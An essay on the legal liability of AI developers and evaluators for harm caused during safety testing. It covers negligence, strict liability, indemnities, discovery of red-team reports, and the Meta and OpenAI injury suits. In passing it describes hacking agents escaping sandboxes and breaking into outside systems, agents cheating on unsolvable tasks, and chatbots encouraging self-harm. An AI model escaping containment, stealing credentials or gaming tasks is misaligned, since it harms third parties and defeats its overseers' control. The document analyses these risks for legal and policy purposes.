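The victim of a containment failure can sue for negligence without proving that anybody intended the break-in. The victim must prove that the tester owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that courts award damages for harm of that kind.

Duty is easy to establish when a test does physical damage. American courts generally expect anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care, even towards strangers. Suppose an AI agent escapes during a hacking test, gets into the controls of a refrigerated warehouse and spoils the food inside. The developer's duty would not disappear just because the warehouse's owner had no contract with the developer and had never heard of the test.

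### The price of an extra layer of isolation

A tester breaches its duty by taking less care than a reasonable tester would. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a precaution is required when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*.

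Here is an example with invented figures. A developer plans a month of hacking tests. Its agents need software packages, which they fetch through a service with a narrow path to the internet. Copying the packages onto machines with no outside connection instead would cost the developer $200,000 in staff time and delay, and would cut the chance of a harmful escape during the month from 2% to 0.5%. An escape would cost outsiders $20 million on average.

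B = $200,000

P × L = (0.02 − 0.005) × $20,000,000 = $300,000

The extra layer costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If an average escape cost only $10 million, P × L would be $150,000 and skipping the layer would be reasonable. Even if an average escape cost $20 million, the developer would not have to pay $150,000 for a further layer that lowered the chance of escape from 0.5% to 0.2%, because that layer would reduce the expected harm by only $60,000.

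Trials rarely use the formula this way. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular agent will escape its sandbox, and juries normally hear arguments about what a reasonable person would have done. The formula still shows which facts matter. For example, a more capable agent raises P, and a cheap way to isolate it lowers B.

The victim must also prove that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken the missing precaution. In the example, the layer would have stopped three escapes out of four, so a court could find that, more likely than not, it would have stopped this one. The developer has a stronger defense if its agent escaped through an unknown flaw that the layer would not have closed. It can also argue that others share the fault. If the agent used a password that the victim had left in a public file, courts in most states would reduce the damages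 by the victim's share.

Victims may struggle to find out what went wrong inside someone else's sandbox. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University's law school says that courts don't always need this detail, and that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the event alone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes a similar rule for models that behave much as a human would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong. The victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. An agent that steals credentials and breaks into a server would clearly qualify. This rule would help victims considerably, but juries might come to treat every escape as proof of carelessness, even where the developer had taken every precaution worth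 taking.

### When the victim has lost only money

Many claims could fail because American courts often refuse to compensate people for negligence that costs them money without injuring them or damaging their property, partly because such losses can spread so widely. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses had lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses from the gas company.

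English law draws a similar line. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the cable that supplied a factory with power. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, but not for the profits on work it could not do while the power was off.

The harm from a typical containment failure is closer to purely financial loss than to property damage. If an agent copies files and uses stolen passwords, the victim pays investigators, resets accounts and perhaps loses customers, but its machines still work. If the agent deletes or corrupts data, the victim can argue that this is property damage, but courts disagree. Some courts have also allowed claims for purely financial loss after data breaches. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group that had allegedly failed to protect their personal details. But the group had collected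 those details from its own staff, whereas a developer has no dealings with most of the companies its agent might attack.

Hacking statutes cover the cost of responding to a break-in but require knowledge or intent, so the victim of a merely careless test could have no claim under either body of law. This also gives the developer less reason to be careful. If victims could recover only $2 million of the $20 million in the example, the developer would face expected damages of $40,000 for skipping a $200,000 precaution. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

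### Custom, published promises and records

Testers may argue in their defence that everybody else does the same. This defence failed in 1932, in another case decided by Learned Hand. The court found a tugboat operator at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. If every leading developer gives hacking agents a path to the internet, that custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find the whole industry careless.

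Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force. For example, a court can use the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to judge whether a developer acted reasonably, even though no law requires developers to follow it.

A developer's own safety framework can also count against it. If the framework promises to test dangerous agents only on isolated machines, a claimant can use that promise to show that the developer knew of the risk and thought the precaution practical. Courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care and not as the legal standard, since otherwise a company with high standards would be worse off than one with none. A cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to promise less.

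A record of the risk decision should include the precautions staff considered and their reasons for rejecting any. A short memo written before the test could justify leaving out the $150,000 layer in the example. A memo in which staff estimated that the $200,000 layer would prevent $300,000 of harm, and then refused to buy it, would be strong evidence of negligence. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

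### Why an uncertain standard deters careful testers too

When courts judge care accurately, negligence law makes care the cheaper choice. For the same month of hacking tests, the expected costs are:

| | Without the $200,000 layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to outsiders | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's cost under negligence | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer's cost under strict liability | $400,000 | $300,000 |

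Under negligence, a developer pays for the harm a test does only if it was careless. Being careful saves the developer $200,000, even after paying for the layer, so it has no reason to drop the test for fear of liability.

Mistakes by courts can lead companies to take too little or too much care. Weil imagines a $900 precaution that would prevent $1,000 of expected harm. A self-interested company will take it only if it is more than 90% sure that a court would hold it liable for an injury, and he considers that accuracy unrealistic. Small errors can instead encourage too much care, because a tester may take extra precautions that prevent little harm if they make a mistaken verdict less likely.

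Other testers may stop testing. Suppose courts wrongly blame careful testers for 30% of the accidents that still happen. The careful developer in the table faces another $30,000 in expected damages, plus lawyers' fees. A large developer can afford that, but a contracted evaluator that expected to earn $25,000 from the test would do better to turn it down, no matter how good its sandbox is.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

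Strict liability avoids the argument about care altogether. The standard example is blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which summarises the law on civil wrongs, gives six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. They fit a hacking test by AI agents only in part:

| Factor | A hacking test by AI agents |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or goods | The likeliest harm is to data and accounts, which may not count |
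| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Modest in most cases, but potentially enormous |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Better isolation would prevent many escapes, though perhaps not all |
| The activity is not common | Fairly few organisations run such tests, but software testing in general is common |
| The activity does not suit its location | Of little relevance to a data centre |
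| The danger outweighs the value to the community | The tests can have considerable public value |

*Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) reviewed about 100 decisions and found that courts usually rejected strict liability because they thought reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Most courts also defined the activity broadly. When a petrol tank leaked, for example, they treated the activity as storing petrol underground, which a careful company can do safely, rather than as storing it in a leaking tank, which no amount of care makes safe. Guidance from Illinois Courts cites a decision that even manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous.

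The *Restatement (Third)* (2010) imposes strict liability on an activity if it meets only two conditions: it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use. The activity's value to the community is no longer considered, so a safety tester loses one of the better arguments against strict liability.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should also drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. A dangerous activity does more damage when many people do it, and he found no country other than the United States that exempts such activities for being common. French courts, for example, impose strict liability for harm done by things under a person's control. But this rule applies to physical objects, so it fits a delivery truck better than an AI agent.

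Eight days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI belongs in the same category as blasting. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older word for "abnormally dangerous".) He relies on developers' own statements that their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are imperfect. He reasons that if some risk remains whatever developers do, they should pay for the harm. Judges and juries would then not have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care means, and developers would have a stronger incentive to improve their safeguards.

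His main example doesn't fit the argument well. He says OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, which suggests that more care would have helped. A court can more easily conclude that negligence law can handle the problem when a claimant has better evidence that a cheap fix would have prevented an escape.

Porcaro also concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss or data theft. Strict liability would therefore do little for most victims of a containment failure unless it also covered those losses. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, especially where hacking leads to physical harm, and suggests that state legislatures could adopt the rule. Legislation looks more promising, because Boston found that courts were rarely willing to apply even the existing rule.

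### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) also favours strict liability but is more concerned with catastrophes. An AI disaster could bankrupt the company responsible or leave no working courts to make it pay, so the threat of damages would not deter it. Weil would instead make the company pay when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation.

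Weil acknowledges that courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm. State courts and legislatures could drop the first requirement. The size of the multiple is a bigger obstacle. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution.

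A containment failure is close to the near misses Weil describes, since an escaped agent may do modest damage while showing that much worse harm was possible. But the jury would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and much of the evidence would come from the developer's own tests, so a developer might reduce its liability by not running them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in tort liability generally, because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society largely relies on them to find. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check in advance that developers investigate these risks properly.

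### Whether fewer tests would be a good thing

Strict liability also affects how often people engage in an activity. Under negligence, a careful company does not pay for the harm its activity still causes, so it can ignore that harm. Courts could in theory ask whether the company should have carried on the activity at all, but they seldom do. Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident. Shavell argues that it will therefore carry on only while the benefits exceed the full costs, including the harm to others.

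In the example, the careful developer's tests still impose $100,000 of expected harm on outsiders. Suppose the tests are worth $250,000 to the developer. Under negligence, its only cost is the $200,000 for the layer, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, it must also cover the expected harm, which raises its costs to $300,000, so it cancels. If nobody else benefits from the tests, cancelling them is the right decision.

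Some reduction in testing would be welcome. A developer might stop rerunning a dangerous test on every minor version of a model, or remove unsolvable tasks that tempt agents to cheat. A court in a negligence case could easily overlook the second precaution.

But safety tests also help people who do not pay for them, such as users who learn to avoid a dangerous model. If these benefits come to $150,000, the tests are worth a total of $400,000 and strict liability has prevented tests that were worth running. Shavell accepts that this can happen. He proposes keeping strict liability and adding a subsidy equal to the benefit to others, which in this case would be a $150,000 payment that persuades the developer to go ahead. Weil similarly recommends grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits the public.

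Strict liability would stop some good tests until somebody works out what a test is worth to the public and pays for it. Hylton (2008) argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* that the choice between negligence and strict liability depends partly on how much an activity benefits others. Ramakrishnan defends negligence on similar grounds, as the rule that takes more account of those benefits.

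Shavell's argument is also weaker where victims can do a lot to protect themselves. He says people will avoid serious injury whether or not they expect compensation, but acknowledges that this doesn't apply when only their property is at risk. A software company that expected full compensation might be slower to cancel leaked passwords, although a court could reduce its damages for an obvious lapse.

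For developers, strict liability for harm their models do after release, as well as for harm done by testing, would be better than a subsidy. A test that found a dangerous flaw would then save the developer money, so the developer would gain much of the benefit that now goes to the public. Strict liability for testing alone could make releasing a model less risky for the developer than testing it first. Contracted evaluators and independent researchers would not share in the savings from finding flaws, because they do not pay for harm the model does later, so negligence looks like the better rule for them.

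### Sharing the risk with a contracted evaluator

If an evaluator with a dozen staff runs a developer's model in its own sandbox, and the agent escapes and causes $20 million in harm, the victim may sue both companies. Porcaro suggests that a hosting provider and a model's user might be jointly and severally liable, meaning that the victim could collect the full amount from either. The evaluator could then owe the entire $20 million. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with other companies sharing it if their choices contributed to the harm.

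The developer and the evaluator can divide the cost of harm by contract, using an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. A sensible contract would make each side pay for what it controls. The evaluator would cover harm caused by flaws in its sandbox, and the developer would cover harm caused by dangerous abilities it knew about but did not disclose. It is hard to tell whether real agreements do this. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

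An evaluator without a negotiated deal would have to rely on the developer's published terms. OpenAI's terms require organisations to cover the company's losses from third-party claims over their use of its services. They also cap OpenAI's own liability, so an evaluator that tested a model free of charge could recover at most $100 from it.

A full indemnity from the developer would protect the evaluator but could make it careless. An evaluator with assets of $3 million cannot lose more than $3 million, so skipping the $200,000 layer exposes it to an expected loss of only $60,000. An unconditional indemnity would remove even that loss. The contract should therefore make the indemnity depend on the evaluator taking agreed precautions.

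Insurance can have a similar effect, because an insurer can refuse to cover an evaluator with a poor sandbox. Weil would require AI companies to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. But existing policies may leave large gaps. The standard American general liability policy states that "electronic data is not tangible property", so its main cover normally doesn't include damage to data. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI. An evaluator probably needs separate cover for cyber incidents and professional errors, and should check that it applies when an agent attacks somebody else's systems. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks.

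An evaluator could also face a claim over a danger it missed. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, left open whether auditors should be liable to the public, as well as to their clients, for faulty audits. The Future Society, a non-profit, told the agency that making auditors absolutely liable would wrongly assume that they can detect novel risks. The non-profit preferred that developers, deployers and auditors share liability.

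The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is one example of how to protect small contractors. Under the Act, a nuclear plant operator's insurance also covers suppliers and contractors who are liable for an accident, and total liability is capped. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A developer could still add its evaluators to its own insurance policy without a cap on what victims can recover.

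## How test findings can become evidence against the tester

Whether a developer took reasonable care depends heavily on what it knew, and its own test reports are often the best proof of what it knew. Suppose a company's red team spends March testing an unreleased companion chatbot by posing as users in distress. In 4% of the long conversations, the chatbot encourages self-harm. The team recommends delaying the launch by a month, and the product manager replies that the company will fix the problem after launch. In June, a user injures himself after a conversation much like the ones in the report, and he sues the company.

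### From the report to a verdict

The user's lawyers will ask in discovery for every test of how the chatbot responds to talk of self-harm. Federal rules let each side demand unprivileged material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if a jury could never see it. That covers chat messages and early drafts as well as the final report. Once the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to keep such material. If it deletes files to hide them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the files were damaging.

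The hearsay rule, which often keeps out statements made outside court, won't help the company much, because it doesn't cover an employee's statements about her own work when the other side uses them against her employer. A contracted evaluator's report is harder to use as proof that the chatbot was dangerous, but the user's lawyers can introduce it to show that the company had received a warning. They can use an independent researcher's email for the same purpose. When Rich Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI and got only an automated reply, he created a dated record of the warning.

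In the chatbot case, the 4% figure helps to prove that the injury was foreseeable. The recommendation to delay identifies a precaution and gives a rough idea of its cost, and the manager's reply shows that the company considered the precaution and rejected it. Without the report, the user would have to establish each of these points through expert evidence.

The report could also expose the company to punitive damages. In California, a claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The claimant must also tie that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent. A product manager may be too junior, so the lawyers will want to know whether anyone more senior read the report.

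The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in fairly slow collisions, and cheap changes would have made the car safer. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award and relied on the crash tests as evidence that Ford knew of the danger.

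*Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis* (Taylor, 1993) argues that manufacturers may be deterred from safety research because the findings can be used against them in court. A claimant can win compensation for a defective design without proving what the manufacturer knew, but needs proof of that knowledge to win punitive damages. A manufacturer that does no research may hope to avoid supplying that proof.

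### What lawyers can keep confidential

A company might try to protect the report by sending it to a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that this can include communications between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. But the Court also said that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The user's lawyers could therefore question the red team under oath about what the chatbot did, even if the company's communications with its lawyer stayed secret.

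A related protection, for work product, covers documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation. Data breach cases suggest how courts might apply it to AI tests. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work and would have wanted much the same report without a lawsuit. Target ran two investigations after its own breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one to inform its lawyers. In 2015, a court let it withhold most of the material from the second.

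Routine red-teaming looks more like Capital One's report, because developers test models to decide whether to release them and would do so even if nobody ever sued. After an incident, a developer could set up a separate investigation under its lawyers, as Target did, but the transcripts and reports from before the incident would remain open to discovery.

Privilege can extend to an outside expert who helps a lawyer give legal advice, which might cover an evaluator hired by the developer's lawyers. But a developer that voluntarily gives a privileged report to a government body usually loses the privilege against everybody else too, because most federal appeals courts reject selective waiver. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to oppose the sharing that safety regulators want.

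#### The privilege for self-criticism

Some courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis, which protects candid internal reviews whether or not a lawyer took part. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), which protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. Taylor wanted courts to apply the privilege to product safety research when a claimant seeks punitive damages. The change would be fairly modest, since the claimant could presumably still use the research to win compensation.

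Courts have mostly moved away from recognising a privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of a ship's safety meetings held before his accident, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the company to produce them. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to review safety, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits, so the risk of having to disclose a review would rarely stop them from doing one. The court later said that it had never recognised the privilege. An AI developer in California would be unwise to rely on it.

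The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends on a guess about incentives. That guess is plausible when an accident would probably lead to a successful claim even without the minutes, as when a seaman slips on a deck, but less so when the claimant could hardly prove the danger without the company's own research.

#### Repairs made afterwards

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives companies some protection when they fix a problem. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the claimant can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault. The claimant can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

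The rule applies only to repairs made after the harm. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in federal court over the July break-in to its systems, the rule would stop it from using later sandbox improvements as proof of negligence. OpenAI's repairs of 5 to 7 July came before the break-in, so Hugging Face could use them as evidence that OpenAI already knew its agents could get out of the sandbox.

In most federal courts, Rule 407 also covers only the remedial measure, not the investigation that led to it. A developer that studies an accident and then repairs the model may keep the repair out of evidence, but not its analysis of the accident. California's version of the rule is narrower. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims, which appear in many of the chatbot injury suits filed there.

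### When not testing is the cheaper choice

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability gives potential injurers the right incentive to learn about their own risks. Because an injurer pays for all the harm it causes, any savings to society from the information also go to the injurer. Under negligence, the incentive depends on how courts set the standard of care. An injurer has good reason to do a sensible amount of research if courts ask what care it would have taken after doing so, but it may learn too much or too little if they judge its care on some other basis.

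The following example shows how the incentive can fail. A test costs $1 million, and the model has a 10% chance of having a flaw. If nobody fixes the flaw, it will cause $100 million in harm. A fix costs $20 million.

This simplified calculation assumes that the test always finds the flaw and the fix removes all the harm. It also assumes that the developer can afford to pay damages, cares only about its average costs, and is strictly liable for any harm a victim can prove. The calculation leaves out punitive damages, legal fees and reputation.

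If every victim can prove a claim, the developer's costs are:

- not testing: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- testing, then fixing any flaw: 1 + (0.1 × 20) = 3
- testing and leaving any flaw: 1 + (0.1 × 100) = 11

The developer tests. It would not fix the model without testing first, because that would cost 20 for a flaw that probably isn't there.

Now suppose that without a test record, victims can prove the cause of their harm only 15% of the time. Not testing then costs the developer 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, while testing and fixing still costs 3. The developer saves 1.5 by not testing, but society loses 7.

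| Developer's choice | Victims can always prove harm | 15% proof without a record; courts can see the record | 15% proof without a record; the record is privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not testing | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing and fixing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Testing, no fix | 11 | 11 | 2.5 |

Making the test record privileged would not persuade the developer to test, even though discovery of that record raises the cost of leaving a flaw from 2.5 to 11. Not testing would still cost 1.5, less than either alternative. Privilege would also remove the developer's reason to fix a flaw it had found. The developer would spend 20 on a fix to avoid certain damages of 100 if a court could see the record, but it would leave the flaw alone if privilege reduced its expected damages to 15.

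In this example, privilege does not change the decision to test, whatever the chance that victims could prove their harm without a record. Testing is worthwhile only if that chance is above 30%, the point at which the cost of not testing rises above 3. The obstacle to testing is that most harm goes uncompensated.

Secrecy can matter if the fix is imperfect, as it often is with AI models. Suppose the fix leaves harm of 20, and victims can prove their claims 40% of the time without a record. Not testing costs 4. If the record lets victims prove their claims over the remaining harm with certainty, testing and fixing costs 1 + 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 5, so the developer doesn't test. If the record is privileged, the cost falls to 1 + 0.1 × (20 + 8) = 3.8, and the developer tests and fixes. The case for privilege is therefore stronger when a careful developer would fix most of the problem and still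 face claims over the rest. A negligence rule that excused this developer for the remaining harm would have a similar effect without hiding anything from victims.

Insurance can make it worthwhile for a company to stay ignorant of its risks, under either strict liability or negligence, even when investigating them costs nothing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) reach this result in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* by assuming that companies dislike uncertainty and can buy insurance at a fair price. A company that investigates may learn that it is dangerous and faces higher costs. One that stays ignorant can buy insurance priced on the average of the good and bad possibilities.

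#### Forced disclosure and the option of silence

Discovery forces a company to reveal bad news after somebody sues. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines a related rule that would require companies to tell customers everything they learn about their products' dangers. In the paper's model, each company can pay to find out how much harm its product will cause. When disclosure is voluntary, customers can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or never looked, so silence lowers sales less than an admission would.

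For example, suppose a developer would earn 12 if a test showed its model was safe and 4 if the test showed it was dangerous. The two results are equally likely, and the test costs 2. If the law requires disclosure, customers assume that a silent developer hasn't tested, and it earns 7. A developer that tests would earn an average of 8, or 6 after the cost of the test, so it doesn't test. If disclosure is voluntary, customers are more suspicious of silence, and a silent developer earns only 6. But a developer that tests can announce a good result and hide a bad one, earning 12 or 6. That averages 9, or 7 after the cost of the test, so the developer tests.

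More testing under voluntary disclosure is not necessarily better for society, because customers unknowingly buy the models that did badly. Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better overall. Voluntary disclosure is better only if the extra good news that reaches customers is worth more than the bad news companies hide, after subtracting the cost of the extra tests.

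They reach the same conclusion if companies are liable for negligence, because a careful company pays nothing and customers bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it no longer matters which rule applies, because customers expect full compensation and don't need to worry about the risk. This result assumes that victims can prove their claims, which was not true in the example with 15% proof. It also concerns customers, so little follows from it about a bystander whose servers an agent attacks.

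The incentive to investigate can be weaker still after release. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor, shows that product liability law discourages manufacturers from learning more about products already in use. He also finds that heavier liability after a recall can lead them to leave products on the market for longer. An AI developer may be similarly tempted to delay withdrawing a popular model, since the withdrawal would not undo the harm to existing users and might encourage them to sue.

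#### Adding a duty to test

Suppose a law requires the test in the first example, and the developer expects to pay an average penalty of 2 for skipping it. Skipping the test then costs 3.5. If courts can see the record, the developer's cheapest choice is to test and fix, at a cost of 3. Any expected penalty above 1.5 would have the same effect.

If the test record is privileged, the same duty leaves society worse off. The developer runs the test, leaves any flaw in place and pays 2.5. Society bears the cost of the test plus the full expected harm, a total of 11, compared with 10 if there were no test. A duty to test therefore works badly when records are privileged, unless the law also requires the developer to fix what it finds.

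Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could regulate research perfectly, it should also require disclosure, because companies could no longer respond by learning less. Real rules are much cruder. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. A duty to run a particular AI test could similarly leave developers free to ignore related dangers that the test doesn't cover. The statutes that now impose such duties vary in what they require and who sees the results.

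### Meta's research on young users

The closest real case involves Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its research into social media and virtual reality. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Families, school districts and state attorneys general then sued Meta.

In September 2025, current and former Meta researchers gave Congress documents and alleged that, after Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on sensitive subjects, including children's safety in virtual reality. According to the documents, staff were told they could involve lawyers so that legal privilege would protect their work, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, told senators that a manager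 had ordered the deletion of evidence from an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta rejected the allegations and said the whistleblowers had chosen documents to create a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including work on young people's safety. It said of the deleted evidence that privacy rules require companies to erase data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The rules do require this, so a deletion does not by itself prove a cover-up.

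In October 2025, in a separate suit by the District of Columbia, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain communications about research on teenagers. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit parts of their work to reduce the company's potential liability. Meta replied that these discussions with lawyers were routine and appropriate, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

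Her ruling was about evidence and did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone, and it does not bind other courts. But how it came about should still worry AI developers. Lawyers give ordinary legal advice when they tell staff to write accurately and avoid legal conclusions that staff are not qualified to draw. If lawyers tell researchers which findings to leave out, a judge may let the other side read that advice, which could be more damaging than the findings.

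Research can end up in court even if the company stops it, as happened with Meta's Project Mercury, a 2020 study of people who stopped using Facebook. In a filing made public in November 2025, lawyers for school districts alleged that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the project. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Both accounts could be true, since a company is more likely to look for flaws in a result it dislikes.

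#### The 2026 verdicts

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%.

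Internal research was part of the evidence in both cases. The Los Angeles jury heard about Project Myst, a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It found that parental supervision had little association with whether teenagers could control their use of social media. The finding was awkward for Meta, which promoted parental controls as a safeguard. In the New Mexico case, a 2021 email came to light in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised the possibility of changing how the company studied social issues. He noted that Apple seemed to do little such research and got less criticism.

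Juries don't give reasons, so no one can tell how much the research influenced the verdicts. The New Mexico jury also saw evidence from investigators who had set up accounts and posed as children, and both juries heard executives testify. Meta disagreed with both verdicts and said it would appeal the one in New Mexico.

The punitive award in Los Angeles is the more worrying part for AI developers, although it was small for a company of Meta's size. The jury had to find malice, oppression or fraud to award punitive damages, and evidence that a company studied a danger makes that finding easier. An executive might conclude that Meta should have done less research. Another reading is that Meta should have acted on what it found. The worked example suggests why companies often don't. If most victims can't prove their claims, a fix may cost more than the company expects to pay in damages.

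### OpenAI's testing record in injury suits

People suing OpenAI over injuries linked to ChatGPT accuse the company of testing too little. Their unproven allegations focus on GPT-4o, a model the company released in May 2024.

*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint by Tech Justice Law on behalf of a Californian man with bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o encouraged both his belief that he was Jesus Christ and his suicide attempt in 2025. It also alleges that Sam Altman overruled his safety team and "compressed months of safety testing into a single week", and quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

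Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* makes similar claims for a pastor who nearly died of blood clots in his lungs in July 2025, after GPT-4o allegedly discouraged him from seeking care. The suit also targets up to ten unidentified employees who allegedly took part in cutting the tests short or overriding advice to delay the launch, and up to ten unidentified investors accused of pressing for a quick release. Including employees as defendants is a serious step because it suggests that individual staff could be sued over testing decisions. The lawyers would need discovery to identify them.

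Claimants who allege that a company acted in haste can argue that it was careless even without a report that identified the danger. If OpenAI skipped tests that its own procedures required, a jury could treat this as evidence of negligence and of a willingness to take risks with users' safety.

Causation is harder to prove. Press reports in 2024 said the hurried week affected a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. Even if OpenAI had spent several months on those tests, they might not have shown how the model would respond to a man in a manic episode over weeks of conversation. Lines and Winters would have to show that a reasonable test programme would have included such conversations, found the problem and led to a fix.

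A complaint filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, tries to use OpenAI's own test results against it. It alleges that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of how it handled single requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on longer conversations while preparing to release GPT-5. If the figures are right, they suggest that a more realistic test was feasible and would have exposed a weakness. They also show how a developer can hurt its position in a case about an older model by improving its tests for a new one. Rule 407 might not keep the later result out of evidence, because the rule covers safety improvements made after the harm, and a test result isn't one.

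A company's admission about one version of a model may be weak evidence about an earlier version. The Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days, but Lines's crisis came in March. His lawyers can argue that the earlier version had the same tendency, but they will need other evidence for it.

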